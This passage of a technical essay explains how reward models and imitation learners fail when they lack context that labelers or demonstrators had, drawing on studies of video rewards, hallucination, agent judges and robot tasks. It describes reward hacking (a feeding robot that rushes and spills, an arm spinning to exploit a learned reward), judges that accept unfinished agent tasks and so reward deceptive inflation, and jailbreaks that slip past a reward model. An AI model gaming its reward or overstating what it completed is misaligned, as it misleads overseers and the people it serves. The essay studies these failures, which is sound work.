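A video-generation study shows how hard it can be to diagnose hidden context after the fact. In *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026) studied a reward model that scores AI-generated videos on five qualities, including how well a video matches its text prompt. The training data contained about 36,900 videos with human scores, and the team estimated how strongly each score influenced the model during training. The estimate is the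 squared prediction error multiplied by the squared length of the vector that represents the video inside the network, so it is largest where the model and the label disagree most.

Among the 1% of text-matching labels with the strongest influence on training, 84.8% were the lowest possible score. Many of the videos with this score matched most of their prompts. One showed a knight riding through fog, as its prompt requested, but had a score of 1. When human reviewers looked at it again, they gave it a 4. Wang and colleagues attribute such scores to rigid labeling rules that conflicted with what the model had learned about images and language before this training. The reward model received the video and the prompt but not the rules, so it couldn't tell a bad match from a good match that had broken a rule.

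Wang and colleagues call this label noise, and hidden context is only one possible explanation. A reward model could learn a strict rule from the labels alone if labelers applied it to every video, but the team's correction suggests that labelers didn't. After reviewers corrected the suspicious 1% and the team retrained the model, its rank correlation with human scores on a separate test set rose from 0.506 to 0.516. The test scores had not changed, so if they also followed the strict rule, moving the training labels away from it should have lowered the correlation. Labelers probably applied the rule unevenly, but we can't tell from the data whether this depended on something specific, such as who was labeling, or was just error.

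### Giving the reward model the context

The direct remedy is to include the missing information in the reward model's input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the task into two steps, identifying the context and then scoring the answers in that context. They prove that the error in the predicted gap between two answers is at most the sum of two parts:

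- the error the reward model would make if it had the true context
- the difference between its predictions for the true context and for the context it was given

The second part can be large. In the earlier example with technical and plain answers, the true gap was 2.20 for specialists and −1.39 for beginners, and a reward model without the context learned a gap of 0.20. If a context-aware model has learned both gaps perfectly but mistakes a beginner for a specialist, it is off by 3.59, compared with 1.59 for the model without context. A system that guesses the context would have to guess correctly more than 57% of the time to match the labeler's choices more often than a policy that always gives the technical answer.

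To test the scoring step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in pairs. Each pair has the same two answers but two different contexts, and the answer that is better in one context is worse in the other. For instance, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer emphasizes nutrition and history, which suits a nutrition class, and the other emphasizes economics, which suits a business competition. Each context was either a short criterion or a longer description of the situation.

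| Reward model | No context | With a criterion | With a situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training on contexts | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Mistral 7B, after training on contexts | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

These are good results for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the examples were deliberately clear. People agreed with the intended answer at least 95% of the time, and a language model wrote all the contexts.

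Models also tend to ignore a context that conflicts with their usual preferences. Another test used a context in which bad answers should get high ratings. A model that followed this context would disagree with most of the choices real users had made between chatbot answers. The original Mistral model still agreed with 64.8% of those choices. After training on contexts, it agreed with 51.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 39.3%.

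With real preferences, finding the right context was harder than using it. When GPT-4 inferred the context from the prompt and the two answers, the trained Mistral model's accuracy at predicting users' choices rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, accuracy reached 90.9%. That figure is too optimistic because the context could then reveal the choice, but it suggests that much of what determined these choices wasn't in the prompt.

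Context is easier to infer when it stays the same across many prompts. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between answers as each user would. The trained reward model matched 52.8% of the choices without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two earlier choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile.

### When context and prompts go together

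Even an accurate context may not help if the training data always pair it with the same kind of prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. If users rate only answers to their own questions, the data will not include beginners' preferences among answers to specialized questions.

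They measured the effect with the relabeled helpfulness and harmlessness data, this time giving the reward models the objective as an input and varying how often it matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, the models did well on new matched examples, but their accuracy fell below 55% on mismatched ones, such as a harmful prompt judged for helpfulness. Nothing in the training data distinguished the effect of the objective from the effect of the prompt, because either one predicted the labels.

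Changes to the network helped when the training data contained some mismatched examples. One version had a separate output for each objective, and another also penalized the network for keeping information that revealed which objective applied. Neither solved the problem when there were no mismatched examples. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend assigning prompts to labelers at random instead of relying on users to label their own prompts.

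This problem also affects the original HH-RLHF data, even though the prompt there usually reveals the objective. A reward model that infers the objective from the prompt may choose the right standard for ordinary prompts but fail on a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as an innocent task.

### Putting the labelers' reasons in the prompt

Some context is too specific to reduce to an objective or a profile. For example, whether an assistant should mention someone's illness in an email depends on who will read it and why. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) studied AI agents that write messages for a user and have access to private records. For each of 1,350 tasks, people compared two messages, marked whether each leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, chose the better message and explained why. The data set contains 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

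A conventional reward model learns from annotations like these and then scores new messages without them. Tamber and colleagues instead put the annotations for a task in a language model's prompt and had this model, the grader, compare new messages for the same task. This made graders more consistent with one another. Across four commercial models, agreement about leaks rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

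Graders could agree with each other more because they all copy the same annotators, so the team also compared their verdicts with its own careful labels for 30 tasks. Agreement with those labels about leaks was 0.45 without annotations, 0.54 when the grader had annotations for the other message in the pair, and 0.59 when it also had annotations for the message it was judging. The 0.54 figure is the most relevant to training, where every message is new.

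The team then used both approaches to train small agents. The table shows the percentage of messages that neither leaked sensitive information nor omitted anything relevant.

| Agent | Before training | Trained reward model | Grader with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The grader in each case was a frozen copy of the agent's starting model. Without the annotations, its rewards made the agent worse, which is good evidence that the annotations caused the improvement. The comparison with the trained reward model is harder to interpret, because that model learned from the preferences and the leak labels but not from the omission labels or the explanations, so it had less information even during training. Agents trained with it omitted relevant information in 59% to 62% of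 messages, compared with 49% to 52% for agents trained with annotations. The final evaluation also relied on language models with human annotations in their prompts.

This method needs several annotations for every training task, and it can pass on only what the annotators knew. They saw a summary of the situation and the two messages, but not the agent's memories or the records it had consulted, so they judged what a message left out mainly by comparing it with the other message.

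People's explanations may also differ from what drove their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. People failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some justified their supposed choice with details from the rejected answer.

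### Why accuracy gives little warning

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on labeled comparisons kept out of training. In the grant example, a reward model that ranks answers with the grant information lower predicts 80% of users' choices, the most any model can achieve without data on their incomes. One that ranks those answers higher predicts 20%, so a developer who picked the more accurate model would pick the harmful one. The jailbreak experiment has a milder version of this problem. Adding the harmlessness labels lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only 4.4 points, and a developer could not tell from that figure that the model would prefer a quarter of the jailbroken answers.

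To measure how weak the signal can be, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random share of the training comparisons, leaving the test labels unchanged. With 10% of the training labels swapped, the accuracy of a model with 86 million parameters fell by only 0.9 points. Its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped, and reached chance only at 50%. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much sooner. It halved with 16.3% of labels swapped for this model, and with 32.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters.

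A reward model fits the average label, so random label errors can shrink the gap it learns between two answers without changing which one scores higher. Suppose labelers choose A over B 90% of the time. Swapping 10% of the labels at random reduces this to 82%, and swapping 30% reduces it to 66%. The learned gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52 and then to 0.66, but accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and A does until half the labels are swapped.

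Small gaps matter once a system starts to optimize the scores, because other errors can then outweigh them. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the unaltered labels then scored the selected answers. They improved less on a random choice as more labels were swapped, and at 50% they did not improve at all. The winning scores still rose as the number of candidates grew, but this would happen with any scoring rule, even a random one, because adding candidates can raise the maximum but not lower it.

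Random swaps are milder than hidden context, which reverses labels for particular kinds of comparisons. Wu also tried two ways of choosing which 30% of the labels to swap. The smaller model reversed its preference on 23% of test pairs when the swapped labels came from the pairs with the largest score gaps, and on 40% when they came from the pairs with the smallest gaps.

Wu's test labels were also free of the added errors, so accuracy could fall when the training labels contained them. But hidden context normally affects test and training labels in the same way, so accuracy may not fall. Developers can get a better warning by having labelers judge the same answers under each objective or set of instructions and measuring accuracy separately for each. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models looked reliable until they were tested on harmful prompts with helpfulness labels and ordinary prompts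 with harmlessness labels.

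## Facts the labeler can check and the reward model cannot

A labeler with a search engine can look up an answer before rating it, so the rating depends on whether the answer is true. The reward model usually receives only the question and the answer, not the search results. Labelers have the same advantage when they check a summary against the source document or try out a program before rating advice about it. In these cases, the reward model can learn only what tends to accompany truth, such as a confident tone, exact figures or agreement with facts from its earlier training.

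### What a guess is worth

Suppose labelers score a correct confident answer 1, a wrong one −2 and a hedge, such as "I'm not sure," 0. If a confident answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2,

so a chatbot should hedge unless p is above 2/3. Suppose also that 80% of the confident answers in the training data are right. A reward model that can't tell true answers from false ones gives them all the average score of 0.4. This beats a hedge, so the policy learns to answer every question confidently. On questions where it is right only 30% of the time, the reward model still predicts 0.4, but the true value is −1.1.

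Retraining the reward model on new labels for the chatbot's own answers would not fix this. Suppose the chatbot is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. The best policy answers the first half confidently, hedges on the rest and gets an average reward of 0.425. If the chatbot answers everything confidently, its answers average about −0.13, and a reward model retrained on them scores hedging higher on every question. If it answers only the first half confidently, those answers average 0.85, and the retrained reward model once again scores confident answers higher on every question.

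Comparisons can make guessing look even better because, as in the grant example, they record which answer wins but not by how much. At 60% accuracy, confident answers are worth −0.2 on average, but they beat a hedge in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them 0.41 higher than the hedge. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman criticized reward models trained on rankings for the same reason, according to The Decoder.

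Real reward models have some ability to judge what is true, because they start out as language models that have learned many facts. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. They trained Llama 2 7B to predict whether answers to trivia and multiple-choice questions were correct. Half of the training answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions, which required knowledge the model lacked, were all correct in one data set and all wrong in another. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to whichever label the unfamiliar training answers had.

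The 80% in the calculation should therefore be the accuracy of confident answers on subjects the reward model has learned little about. If the labeled answers come from a policy with the same gaps in knowledge, most of those confident answers may be wrong, and the reward model can learn to score them low. If they come from people or larger models with more knowledge, most may be right. The reward model then learns to score confident answers high on subjects where the policy has to guess.

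Kang and colleagues argue that overestimated rewards tend to do more harm than underestimated ones. They built conservative reward models that avoid overestimating rewards for unfamiliar answers, and found that language models trained with them wrote factual biographies and plot summaries more reliably than those trained with standard reward models.

When the reward does depend on truth, a policy can learn when to abstain instead of guessing. In another of their experiments, a correct multiple-choice answer earned a reward of 2 and a wrong one earned −3, so a blind guess among four options averaged −1.75. The trained model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, but abstained when doing so earned 0.

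### Imitating people who know more

Copying example answers can teach a model to guess even without a reward model. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, considers a model that imitates a person with more information. Let x be the person's response and h the facts that only the person has. The best imitation the model can learn is

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h), summing over the possible facts h.

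Sampling a response from this distribution is equivalent to guessing h and then acting as if the guess were an observation.

Suppose support staff can see each customer's order and tell 70% of customers that their parcel will arrive tomorrow and 30% that it will take a week. A model that imitates the staff without seeing the orders learns to give these answers in the same proportions and with the same confidence, so it is wrong 42% of the time. It also doesn't learn to ask for the order number, because the staff never had to.

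Developers could add the missing information to the model's input, but Gao warns that if they forget something, the model will guess without any sign that it is guessing. When the model instead has more information than the person it imitates, it may collect information it doesn't need and then make the same poor decision as that person.

Schulman's talk made a similar argument about facts from pretraining. Fine-tuning a model on the genre of *Star Wars* teaches it to state what it knows if it has already learned the genre, but fine-tuning it on the title of the Han Solo spin-off teaches it to produce a title anyway if it has never learned that title. The people who write the examples usually can't tell whether the model already knows the answer. Schulman predicted that, for the same reason, small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more.

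*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) names the idea and also describes the opposite error, in which the model learns to withhold information because the examples give "I don't know" as the answer to questions it could have answered.

Schulman proposed reinforcement learning as part of the solution, since it can teach a model when to express uncertainty. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, extends the argument, claiming that made-up answers will get bad scores in the long run. That requires a scorer that can recognize made-up answers. A reward model that gives every confident answer 0.4 would encourage guessing, just as imitation does. Schulman acknowledged part of this problem, noting that labelers may lack the information to check a claim and that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right."

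A commenter on Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, hallucinated more after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone, according to OpenAI's results. Another commenter replied that this was true only of the largest model. If the objection is right, it is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning reduces guessing regardless of what the reward model can check.

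### Tests of the mismatch account

In an early test, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions and varied how many of the facts were new to the model. They counted a fact as new if the model never produced it in 170 attempts.

The model learned unknown facts slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to how many it learned. After training on unknown facts alone until it had memorized them, it correctly answered 55.8% of questions about facts it had previously known well, compared with 98.4% after equally long training on well-known facts. Stopping early avoided most of the harm because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts.

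Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" also helped. When half of the training facts were unknown and training stopped early, the model originally answered every test question and got 43.0% right. After the change, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Under the scoring in the guessing example, its average improves from −0.71 to −0.09 per question, although it correctly answers fewer of all the questions, about 36%.

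The "I don't know" labels have to be on questions that are unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues trained two models on equal numbers of these labels. The model with labels on unfamiliar questions hedged more as questions became less familiar, while familiarity made no difference to how often the model with labels on random questions hedged.

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that learning unknown facts had taught their model to answer without relying on its knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence for a different cause. They taught a small model up to a million invented facts, each assigning a fictional place to a real country. The places had either random codes for names or names built from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena.

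Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones. After training on a million new facts, the model's accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 39 points when the names resembled real ones, but by no more than 4 points when they were codes. If the new facts had simply taught the model to guess, both kinds of name should have caused similar losses. With 10,000 facts, the loss increased steadily the more the model's internal representations of the invented places resembled those of real cities.

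In the main experiment with real facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by about 15 points. A penalty for moving too far from an earlier version's output probabilities reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts as without it.

This is strong evidence against the view that every unfamiliar fact makes a model more prone to guess. But Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on questions the model could once answer, and Gao and Schulman were also concerned with questions it could never answer. Kang and colleagues' results are more relevant to those. When the correct answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the training data were always B or C, the model's answers to new unfamiliar questions approached an even split between B and C. So both processes can contribute to hallucination.

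### Giving the reward model evidence

Schulman also suggested having chatbots retrieve and cite sources. If an answer comes with the passage it relies on, the reward model can compare two texts instead of recalling a fact. Goldberg argues that language models make such comparisons fairly reliably, and proposes rewarding a model's answers according to how well they match answers written by people. Comparing an answer with its cited passage can show that the passage supports the answer, but not that the passage is genuine or accurate.

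*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to a chatbot that answers questions about images. The researchers collected 10,000 human preferences and told labelers to put accuracy ahead of helpfulness. The reward model also received the image, but it sometimes failed to detect when an answer described something that wasn't in it.

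The team therefore added text to the reward model's input, both in training and in use. For general questions, they added five human-written captions of the image. For some multiple-choice questions, they added three written explanations of the answer. The reward also penalized choosing a wrong option, and it penalized length because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

On a test in which GPT-4 rated the answers, the smaller chatbot's relative score rose from 86.3 before RLHF to 94.1 afterward. On a new test of hallucination, the system did 60% better than other models. Both results are for the complete system, so they don't show how much the captions contributed.

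Captions also leave out details. In one of the paper's examples, a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" slogan is the reference answer's evidence that a photo shows an airport in Houston. The trained chatbot named a particular airport and said the sign identified it. A caption that mentioned only an airport in Houston would not contradict the chatbot's answer.

### Rewards from a model's internal features

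A reward model may not need to know the facts. In the guessing example, it would only need to separate the questions the chatbot gets right 95% of the time from those it gets right 30% of the time. Confident answers would then score 0.85 on the first group and −1.1 on the second, which favors the best policy.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of information in a model's internal activity. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to label claims by a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, as supported or hallucinated. They then trained probes, small networks that take Gemma's internal activity as input, to predict the labels without searching. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it. Other probes, trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on these repairs, supply part of the reward. Scoring a repair this way costs about one-ninetieth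 as much as using Gemini.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. It used the probes to monitor Gemma's answers and to choose the best of 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained policy hallucinating less before any repairs. Another 35 came from inserting the repairs into the answer as Gemma wrote it, and 13 from resolving the flagged claims. Monitoring the original model and inserting its repairs reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% without any reinforcement learning.

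The probes learn from labels that depend on a web search, but they score new claims using only Gemma's internal activity. They may therefore miss a false claim if that activity looks the same as it does for a true one.

### Judging whether an agent finished

The truth of an agent's claim to have completed a task depends on the state of the software. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well 27 AI judges reproduce human verdicts on such claims. The task writers explored the software first. Agents then attempted the tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers, and three annotators reviewed each complete recording, including every screenshot, action and written thought. Two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The annotators counted a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified it through the software.

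The AI judges received the text of every step but only the last five screenshots. The table shows results for all 1,019 recordings and for 284 hard ones, most of which the annotators had disagreed about. The team trained its own cheaper judge, OS-Shepherd-35B.

| Judge | Accuracy, all | Failures accepted, all | Accuracy, hard | Failures accepted, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 69.7% | 30.3% |
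| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 67.3% | 32.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.9% | 20.8% | 54.8% | 57.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 13.8% | 62.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 31.1% | 98.5% |

About 70% of the hard recordings are failures, so a judge that rejected every one would match the best accuracy in the table. Two-thirds of the judges' errors were approvals of unfinished tasks. A reward model with this bias would encourage deceptive inflation.

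Missing screenshots don't seem to be the main cause. Varying the number of screenshots from 1 to 16 changed a judge's accuracy by only two or three points, with no clear trend. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. The judges apparently rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, so more screenshots may not help unless training also teaches the judges to check that account. Still, 16 screenshots cover only a small part of the longest runs, which have up to 100 steps.

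The team trained OS-Shepherd without new human labels, using recordings on which strong AI judges agreed. This filters out many uncertain verdicts, but a mistake that all the strong judges made would remain in the training data.

### Reference answers for the grader and the value estimator

Giving the grader a reference answer changes what the policy gets rewarded for. In the guessing example, a grader with the correct answers could score each right answer 1 and each wrong answer −2, and the policy would learn to hedge where it is usually wrong.

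Some reinforcement learning methods also train a value estimator, or critic, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. Giving the reference answer only to the critic doesn't change the reward. If the grader scores every confident answer 0.4, an accurate critic predicts 0.4 for those answers, and the policy still learns to guess.

The critic's purpose is to reduce noise. Training makes the words in an answer more or less likely according to the advantage,

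A = R − V,

where R is the answer's reward and V is the critic's prediction before each word. V is the same whichever word comes next, so subtracting it doesn't change which word is better on average. It does help separate a good choice from an easy question. A reward of 1 tells the policy little if the critic had already predicted 0.95, but a great deal if it had predicted 0.1.

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a condition under which extra information for the critic leaves the policy's objective unchanged. The information must be independent of the policy's next word, given the text so far. A fixed reference answer meets this condition, but the final reward for the policy's own answer does not. A critic that received the final reward could predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

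Critics with extra information led to higher training rewards than ordinary critics in all four experiments, each repeated two or three times. The largest gain was in Sudoku, where the critic received the solved grid while the policy had to solve the puzzle. An ordinary critic would have to work out much of the solution to tell whether a partly filled grid was still correct. In a task that required predicting what programs do, the critic instead received the policy's other answers to the same question and their rewards.

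Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, gave a critic the reference answers to 1,460 math problems. The grader already used these answers to set rewards, but the policy never received them. Training rewards rose faster, but accuracy on separate competition problems peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting to the small training set. In this experiment, the policy's updates relied partly on the critic's later predictions, so errors in those predictions could bias what the policy learned. Venkatraman and colleagues avoided that bias by comparing each prediction only with the final reward.

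## Robots whose inputs differ from their teachers'

Someone teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee can see how full the mug is and whether it is about to pass over a laptop. The robot may have only its joint angles and a camera image. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference in two steps. First, the person and the robot receive different observations, o_H and o_R, of the same state. Then each condenses those observations into a representation of what matters for the task, φ_H(o_H) for the person and φ_R(o_R) for the robot.

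The person's judgments and demonstrations depend on the person's representation, φ_H, but the robot's learning algorithm treats them as if they depended on the robot's representation, φ_R. Better sensors can bring the robot's observations closer to the person's without fixing this mismatch. A robot whose camera shows the laptop will still carry coffee over it if its representation leaves out the distance between the coffee and the laptop.

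Bobu and colleagues measure how well the representations match with the score

−Σ ‖F φ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ × (number of dimensions of φ_R),

summing over the possible states and using whichever F gives the smallest error. F is a linear map, so it can only weight the robot's features and add them up. The first term penalizes a robot that lacks something the person uses, and the second penalizes every extra feature.

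Suppose the person cares about the mug's tilt and its distance from the laptop, and λ is 0.1. A robot that records only the tilt cannot reproduce the distance, so it might have a squared error of 4 and a score of −4.1. A robot that records both features scores −0.2. Adding ten irrelevant features lowers that to −1.2. Raw camera images may contain all the necessary information, but they do badly on both terms because they have many dimensions and no weighted sum of pixels gives the distance to a laptop.

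The score treats all extra features as equally bad, but the damage they do depends on how they correlate with the labels and on how the policy behaves after training on the learned reward.

### Why hiding the food harmed only the reward model

Hiding the food data from the reward model ruined the feeding robot's performance, but a policy with the same limited inputs did well when trained on the true reward. The reward model needed the food data to evaluate the robot's behavior, even though the policy could choose good actions without it.

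The simulator counted the food when it calculated the true reward, so every spill lowered the policy's reward. The policy could therefore learn by trial and error to move the spoon without spilling. The positions of the spoon, mouth and joints are enough to repeat that movement, even if the policy never receives data on where the food went.

A reward model evaluates movements it did not choose. The one in this experiment scored each moment separately, using only the robot's current state and action. Once the food had fallen, an empty spoon at the mouth could look exactly like a full one, so the model had to give them the same score. That score was high because moments with the spoon near the mouth came mostly from good trajectories.

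Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for each moment the spoon is near the mouth, in an episode of 200 moments. A robot that moves carefully reaches the mouth after 80 moments, delivers the food, and scores 120. If it rushes, it gets there after 30 moments and scores 170, despite spilling everything. A policy that maximizes this score will therefore rush, even though the person gets no food.

Tien and colleagues found that the reward model without food data put too much weight on the inputs it did have. It relied more on one component of the distance between spoon and mouth, and it learned accidental correlations with a joint angle and two components of the robot's action. The policy trained with this reward model then reached situations far from those in the training data. The KL divergence between the two sets of situations, which is zero when their distributions are the same, was 45.7.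 It was 4.7 when the reward model had the food data.

The EPIC distance between two rewards is zero if they lead to the same behavior. On the training data, the distance between the learned reward and the true one was 0.17 with food data and 0.68 without. A developer who knew the true reward could therefore have spotted the problem before training a policy, but with human labelers, nobody has the true reward to compare against.

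### Inputs that the labels ignore

A reward model can also fail when it has all the information it needs. In their main experiments, Tien and colleagues gave the model every input that affects the true reward, along with others that don't, and 52,326 comparisons without labeling errors.

| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
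| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy than for the one trained on the true reward, so poor optimization didn't cause the failures. The feeding result is also much lower than the 97.3% achieved with a fully informed reward model in the hidden-food experiment, so how much hiding the food hurts performance depends on which fully informed run is used for comparison. Both results are far above the 4.0% achieved without food data.

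The reaching arm is the clearest case of harm from extra inputs. The true reward depends only on the distance from fingertip to target and on the torques. The reward model also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. It correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored a spinning folded arm much higher than either. The spinning policy had a return of 45.0 under the learned reward and −42.7 under the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward had returns of 3.4 and −5.6, respectively.

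A small error in a weight can have this effect if the policy can make the input very large. Suppose the reward model wrongly adds 0.01 points per unit of joint speed, and speeds in the training data never exceed 5. The error then changes a score by at most 0.05, so it rarely changes which of two clips scores higher. But an arm that spins at a speed of 500 gains 5 points from the error. Test comparisons come from the same source as the training comparisons, so they don't include arms spinning this fast and can't reveal the error.

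More labels of the same kind did little to help. Increasing the comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the reaching arm's success rate from 4% to 10%, but its true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Removing the irrelevant inputs helped a great deal, and performance on this task worsened almost linearly with the number that remained.

Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help the feeding robot, because its main error involved a relevant one, the distance between spoon and mouth. In most training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of bringing it closer to the mouth, so the robot moved it past the patient's face and behind the head. The distance has to remain an input, but the model needed more examples of spoons on the wrong side of the mouth.

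The scratching robot's third problem was that its reward model didn't learn to combine its inputs to detect a successful scratch, even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. A successful scratch requires touching the right spot, moving far enough from the previous point of contact and not pressing too hard, and the inputs included all the measurements needed to check this. Performance rose sharply when the team added one input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. This supports Bobu and colleagues' decision to require a simple map between the two representations, because a reward model may fail to learn information that a network could in principle work out from its inputs.

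Labeling errors made these problems worse. When a simulated labeler that followed the Bradley–Terry rule mislabeled just under 3% of the pairs, the policies performed far worse than with perfect labels, even though test accuracy, the usual check, was at least as high. In the feeding task, the reward learned from the noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data than the one learned from perfect labels (an EPIC distance of 0.14 against 0.17), but further from it on the situations that policies reached during training (0.16 against 0.13).

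Tien and colleagues tried two ways to address the policy's departure from the training data, and neither worked. First, they penalized the policy for reaching unfamiliar situations, which they identified with a second, previously trained network. The policy learned to exploit that network's errors too, and performance got worse. They also tried collecting more labels. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving ten trajectories from the latest policy and trained both networks further. Test error stayed low, but the policies still performed poorly. The team calls this experiment preliminary, but it suggests that continued labeling, which seemed necessary after the 2017 Pong result, is not always sufficient.

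### Imitating a demonstrator who knows more

Robots that learn by copying people, without a reward model, face the same problem as chatbots that imitate better-informed writers. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who demonstrates a movement around an obstacle that the robot can't detect. The robot learns the detour and makes it even when nothing is in the way.

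Whether copying can work depends on what else the robot can observe. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) considers a self-driving car that learns from a human driver but has no microphone. The driver looks ahead and listens for horns from cars behind and to the side.

In the numerical version, three variables describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The horn sounds if an odd number of them are 1. The right decision is, say, to brake exactly when the horn sounds. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a driver who follows the horn always earns 1. A car with cameras on every side can't hear the horn, but it sees all three variables, so it can work out when the horn would sound and also earn 1. Without the side cameras, the traffic it can't see is equally likely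 to make braking right or wrong, so every policy earns 0.5 on average.

The feeding robot needed the missing data only to evaluate its behavior, so a correct reward solved the problem. But the car needs the missing data to choose its action, so even a perfect reward model couldn't raise its average above 0.5.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a general test for a single decision:

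1. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences, including the expert's action and the outcome.
2. Delete the arrows that leave the action. Any path that still connects the action to the outcome runs through a common influence on both.
3. Look for a set of variables, all visible to the learner, that blocks every remaining path.

If such a set exists, the learner can match the expert's performance by copying how the expert acts for each combination of values in the set. In the horn example, the remaining paths go from the action back to the horn, then to the surrounding cars, and then to the outcome. Seeing all the cars blocks these paths, but one stays open if the learner lacks the side cameras.

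In the paper's example, drones filming a highway record the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights, which the drivers behind react to. The tail light affects both what a driver does and whether that action is a good one, so the test for whether copying is safe fails. In a numerical version, a policy that perfectly copies the drivers' behavior given positions and speeds scores 0.5, while the drivers score 1. Copying would be safe if the light affected only the drivers' actions, not the outcome.

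Passing the test is necessary and sufficient for imitation to work in every environment that fits the diagram. When the test fails, imitation may still succeed in a particular environment, and Zhang and colleagues show how the probabilities in the recorded data can sometimes be used to find a way. The test also takes the diagram as given, so it can reveal the problem of drones not recording tail lights only if someone already knows that drivers use them.

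With several decisions in a row, checking each one separately can give the wrong answer about whether a learner can match the expert. Kumor and colleagues construct a case where an expert's first action copies a hidden variable, and the second copies a visible signal that mixes this variable with another hidden one. The two actions combine so that the expert always earns a reward of 1. A learner can copy the second action exactly but has to guess the first, so it averages 0.5, even though the setup satisfies a standard criterion for sequences of decisions. Kumor and colleagues correct the test by working backward from the last decision and assuming at each step that the learner, not the expert, will make the later ones. The corrected test can also show that imitation is possible in sequences where it first looks impossible, because a later action sometimes cancels the effect of an earlier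 mistake.

### Using history to find out what the expert knew

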